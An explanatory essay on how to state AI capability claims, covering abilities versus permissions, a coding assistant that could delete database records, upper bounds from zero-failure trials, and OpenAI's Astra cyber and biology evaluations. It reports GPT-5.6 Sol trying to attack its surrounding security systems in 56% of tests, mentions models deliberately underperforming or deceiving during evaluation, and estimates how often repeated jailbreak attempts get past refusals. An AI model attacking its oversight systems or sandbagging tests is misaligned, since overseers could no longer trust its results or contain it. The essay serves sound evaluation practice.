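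Their argument is a good reason to report the system and its context together, but a weaker reason to deny that the person alone has any relevant power. Wotto and a tennis player without a racquet both lack a specific ability. But Wotto would presumably do about as well as Otto if somebody drove him to Manhattan, and the tennis player keeps her general ability to serve.

### Being able and being allowed

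People often say "can" when they mean "may". An employee who stands in for a sick manager can issue orders because she has the authority to. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, separate this sense from the others by asking whether a thing would have to change physically to gain or lose the power. Steel has to change physically to lose its power to cut softer metals, whereas an assistant professor gets tenure when somebody signs a document and needn't change physically. They call the steel's power a disposition and the professor's status a *role*.

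They define a capability as a disposition that some organism or group of organisms has, or once had, an interest in seeing realised. The interest can be hostile, so a man's brain tumour has capabilities by this definition if his enemies want him dead. Likewise, a model's disposition to write malware is a capability because criminals want malware. A disposition to corrupt backup files by accident might interest nobody, and then it wouldn't be a capability, but a company would still be wise to test for it.

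On this account, a system can keep a capability after losing every opportunity to use it. An undamaged heater keeps its function even when encased in concrete, and a model keeps its capability behind a perfect filter. Beverley and colleagues differ from Harding and Sharadin over what has the capability. They regard code as a pattern that people can copy, and hold that only hardware running the code has capabilities. This disagreement rarely matters in an evaluation, where the hardware is already running, but it matters more for a stolen file of weights, which is useless until the thief finds computers powerful enough to run it.

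The question about physical change doesn't distinguish between a model with no internet connection and one that is forbidden to go online, because removing the connection and adding the rule both leave the weights unchanged. But the forbidden model will reach the internet if it breaks the rule, while the disconnected one will fail however often it tries. So we also need to ask whether an attempt would succeed.

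Programmers use the word "permission" for both rules and obstacles, which makes the two easier to confuse. A line in the system prompt that forbids deleting files is a rule, and the model might break it. A user account without deletion rights is an obstacle, because the database will reject any delete command sent from that account.

### A coding assistant without a database

Suppose a company tests a language model and finds that it usually writes correct commands in SQL, the standard language for databases, when given a description of the tables and a request such as "list the customers who ordered twice in May". The company then deploys it as a coding assistant in a chat window, with no connection to any database. The assistant declines when employees ask for commands that delete records. A manager wants to know whether it can delete the customer records, now or after the company connects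 it to the database.

| Power | Kind | Without a connection | What would expose it | Once connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To write a correct command on request | Disposition | Yes | A request and a description of the tables | Unchanged |
| To decline deletion requests | Disposition | Yes | Deletion requests in many wordings | Needs new tests, because the context has changed |
| To write correct deletion commands | General ability | Probably, but refusals mask it | The same requests after light fine-tuning to remove refusals | Unchanged |
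| To run commands on the customer database | Specific ability | No | An instruction to run a harmless command | Yes, if the assistant can use the connection |
| To delete customer records | Specific ability | No | A clean-up task on a copy of the database | Yes, if its account has deletion rights and its refusals sometimes fail |
| To reach the database through employees who paste in its commands | Affordance | Yes | Watching what employees do with its answers | Yes, though it no longer needs them |
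| To reach the database directly | Affordance | No | A check of the connection and the account's rights | Yes |

The company never tested deletion commands, but there is good indirect evidence that the model can write them. In SQL, a command that lists inactive customers and one that deletes them can use exactly the same condition to pick out those customers. The main difference is that one begins with SELECT and the other with DELETE. A model that reliably gets the condition right in SELECT commands can very probably write the matching DELETE commands too.

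Connecting the assistant leaves its weights unchanged but makes its mistakes more harmful. If it wrongly complies with one deletion request in a thousand, a connected assistant deletes the records, while an unconnected one only writes a command that somebody still has to run.

The assistant also might not refuse requests that involve deleting records but don't mention it. For example, an employee might ask it to merge duplicate customers or to make a table match a spreadsheet, and both tasks can involve deletion. A test that uses only explicit requests to delete would miss such cases.

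The statement "the assistant can't delete our records" is true before a company connects the assistant to its records system and may be false afterwards, even if the assistant has never deleted anything. Adding a rule against deletion wouldn't make the statement true again, but removing deletion rights from the account it uses would, provided the assistant couldn't get access to another account with those rights.

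### When nothing happens in 300 trials

Before connecting the assistant, the company could give it maintenance tasks on a copy of the database and count how often it deletes a record it should have kept. Suppose this never happens in 300 trials. If the true probability of a wrong deletion is p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

To find the largest p that remains reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

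p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a behavior appears in none of 300 trials, the *95% upper bound* on its rate is 0.99%, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials without the behavior would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials with no wrong deletion | 95% upper bound | Wrong deletions in a million uses at that rate | Chance that the test misses a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
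|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |

If the assistant wrongly deletes a record once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 300 trials will usually show no wrong deletions. Over a million tasks, it will make about 100. The company needs around 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Repeating the same few tasks doesn't produce independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 10 tasks that the assistant attempts 30 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the task. The company then effectively has only 10 observations, and the upper bound on the share of tasks that lead to a wrong deletion is 26%. This is realistic, since GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the METR tasks near its time horizon. The company will usually learn more from trying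 new tasks than from repeating old ones.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose one real request in a hundred is to merge duplicates, and the assistant wrongly deletes something in half of those cases. That makes 5,000 wrong deletions in a million requests. If the test includes no such requests, running it 30,000 times won't reveal the problem. The calculation also can't distinguish a model that lacks a capability from one that is deliberately underperforming.

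A single wrong deletion proves that a system can make one but gives little information about how often it does. One wrong deletion in 300 independent trials is compatible with any rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%. One good observation may therefore be enough to support the claim that a system can do something, while the claim that it does so less than once in 10,000 uses needs tens of thousands of trials. No number of trials without a wrong deletion can prove that the rate is zero.

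### What official statements commit their authors to

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit *zero-day* flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

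"Cannot rule out" is a claim about evidence. OpenAI claimed only that its tests so far did not exclude the capability, which would have been true even if later tests had put Astra well below the level. The company still responded by tightening the security around the model, monitoring its use for risky actions, and pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

On 1 September OpenAI made a much stronger claim in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). It wrote that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and explained this as what the model can do "with the right tools and access". This implies that Astra would succeed with some set of tools and some level of access, but not that an ordinary customer has them.

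The evidence was also of a different kind, because it consisted of demonstrations. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results strongly support the claim that Astra can do such things at all. The threshold refers to *many* systems, though, so applying it requires an inference from the systems OpenAI tested to many others. That inference is reasonable, since Astra succeeded against quite different kinds of software.

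OpenAI also states that the benchmark results it published with the designation reflect the access that comes with Daybreak Blue, a programme meant to expand defensive security work, rather than the default production configuration. Someone who reads that Astra is Critical and then asks the ordinary product for an exploit is testing a different bearer, so a refusal is no evidence against the designation.

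Headline scores need similar care. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. This benchmark is built from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra made five attempts at each flaw and got full credit if one succeeded completely. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still score about 97% on average, so we can learn little from the 100% score about how reliable a single attempt is.

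OpenAI suspects that Astra's familiarity with old flaws also inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled another published flaw and succeeded with that. For a fairer test, OpenAI built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-day flaws during the test.

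### Results without safeguards

Developers often report what a model does "without safeguards", which can mean that they switched off the filters around it or used a version that doesn't refuse. Astra correctly answered 48.4% of questions about fixing failed biology experiments, and OpenAI also reports a "refusal-adjusted" score of 63.5%. The first score is closer to what a user would get from the model as tested, and the second is closer to what the model could answer if it didn't refuse. Both are above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, which is based on human experts' scores.

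For the most dangerous areas of biology, OpenAI also tests a *helpful-only* version, which is meant to answer requests that the released model would refuse. This version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the released model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model 0.35, with a threshold of 0.60. On a test about which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the released model scored 0.42 and a helpful-only model 0.45, with a threshold of 0.75.

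The helpful-only version is a somewhat different model, so it can be worse at some things for reasons unrelated to refusals. Testing both versions and using the better score, as OpenAI did for the protein test, is a sensible precaution. Results like these show only that neither version reached the threshold on these tests, and further training or tools might still have raised the scores. OpenAI also describes its thresholds for the new biology tests as preliminary.

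OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The strength of a zero as evidence depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 20 independent tests would be compatible with a true rate of 14%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%. On 9 September OpenAI correctly clarified in the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It would be good to print that sentence beside every such result.

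A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is unable to help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts of the same quality would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and other safeguards might still stop the answer.

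### What the European code asks for

A company could make its model appear to fall below almost any capability threshold by testing it badly. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets requirements for elicitation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during a test. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Possible measures include giving the model more computation, better tools, different prompts or fine-tuning.

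A company may need one evaluation that matches what misusers could do and another that matches expected use. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen the weights could fine-tune them, while an ordinary customer can only change the prompt, so a result from one setting could be badly wrong for the other. What counts as "state of the art" also changes, so a company can't keep using last year's method just because it was good enough then.

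The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. A company's statement that it follows the code therefore shows which standard it has accepted for its tests, but not what the tests found.

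### Precaution and exaggeration

Some people would say that it is better to overstate a model's dangerous capabilities than to understate them, because a false alarm wastes some money while a missed danger may contribute to a disaster.

This is a strong argument for acting on small probabilities, but it doesn't support reporting them as large ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a capability that would lead to $1 billion of damage, and that controls costing $5 million would prevent the damage. The expected loss without the controls is $20 million, so they are worth buying. Reporting that the model has the capability, without giving the probability, would seem to justify spending up to $1 billion.

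Exaggeration also harms safety. If evaluators call every new model dangerous, nobody can tell which warnings to take seriously. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. OpenAI, for example, expects its safeguards for Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security.

The case for overstating is stronger when a rule requires precautions only after an evaluator finds that a model *has* a capability. An evaluator who puts the chance at 30% must either say the model lacks the capability and leave people unprotected, or say the model has it and mislead them. The remedy is to change the rule so that precautions begin when the evaluator can't rule the capability out, as they did at OpenAI in August.

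But a rule like that should specify the success rate to exclude, the conditions and the amount of elicitation. Otherwise, an evaluator could truthfully say of any model that they can't rule out a rare success, since no amount of testing brings the upper bound to zero. The rule could, for example, ask a developer to exclude a success rate above 1 in 1,000 for attackers who can fine-tune the model. That would take about 3,000 independent trials without a success, on versions fine-tuned for the task.

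Precaution can also justify Harding and Sharadin's lower standard of reliability for harmful abilities. A model that writes a working exploit once in a hundred attempts might count as able to attack a system, though nobody would say that a person whose programs worked that rarely was able to program. An evaluator who adopts the lower standard should say so and still report the 1% success rate.

### A complete claim

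A complete claim names the bearer, the behaviour, the conditions, the probability and the effort that went into elicitation. For the connected coding assistant, it might read:

> We tested the assistant as deployed in September, with its usual system prompt and an account that has deletion rights. In 600 different maintenance tasks on a copy of the customer database, it never deleted a record that the task required it to keep. For tasks like these, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong deletions is 0.5%. Two testers also spent 40 hours rewording requests to provoke a wrong deletion, without success. They did not fine-tune the model.

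The company could add a claim about the model itself, for example that it wrote correct deletion commands for 96 of 100 requests after fine-tuning on 20 examples to remove its refusals. This claim and the one about the assistant can both be true. The manager needs the claim about the assistant to decide whether to connect it, and the claim about the model to judge what somebody could do with a copy of the weights.

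The behaviour needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. "Deleted a record that the task required it to keep" is better than "caused damage", because a tester can check it by comparing the database before and after. The claim also needs a date, because developers update models and correct their tests. On 22 September, for instance, OpenAI revised Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

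Elicitation effort is the hardest element to report because it has no standard unit. Someone new to databases may find less in forty hours than an expert finds in one, and we can't infer from either figure what fine-tuning would have revealed. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting the computation that fine-tuning needs, but this would measure only part of the effort. For now, the most useful report lists what the testers tried, how long they spent, what access they had, and which obvious methods they left out.
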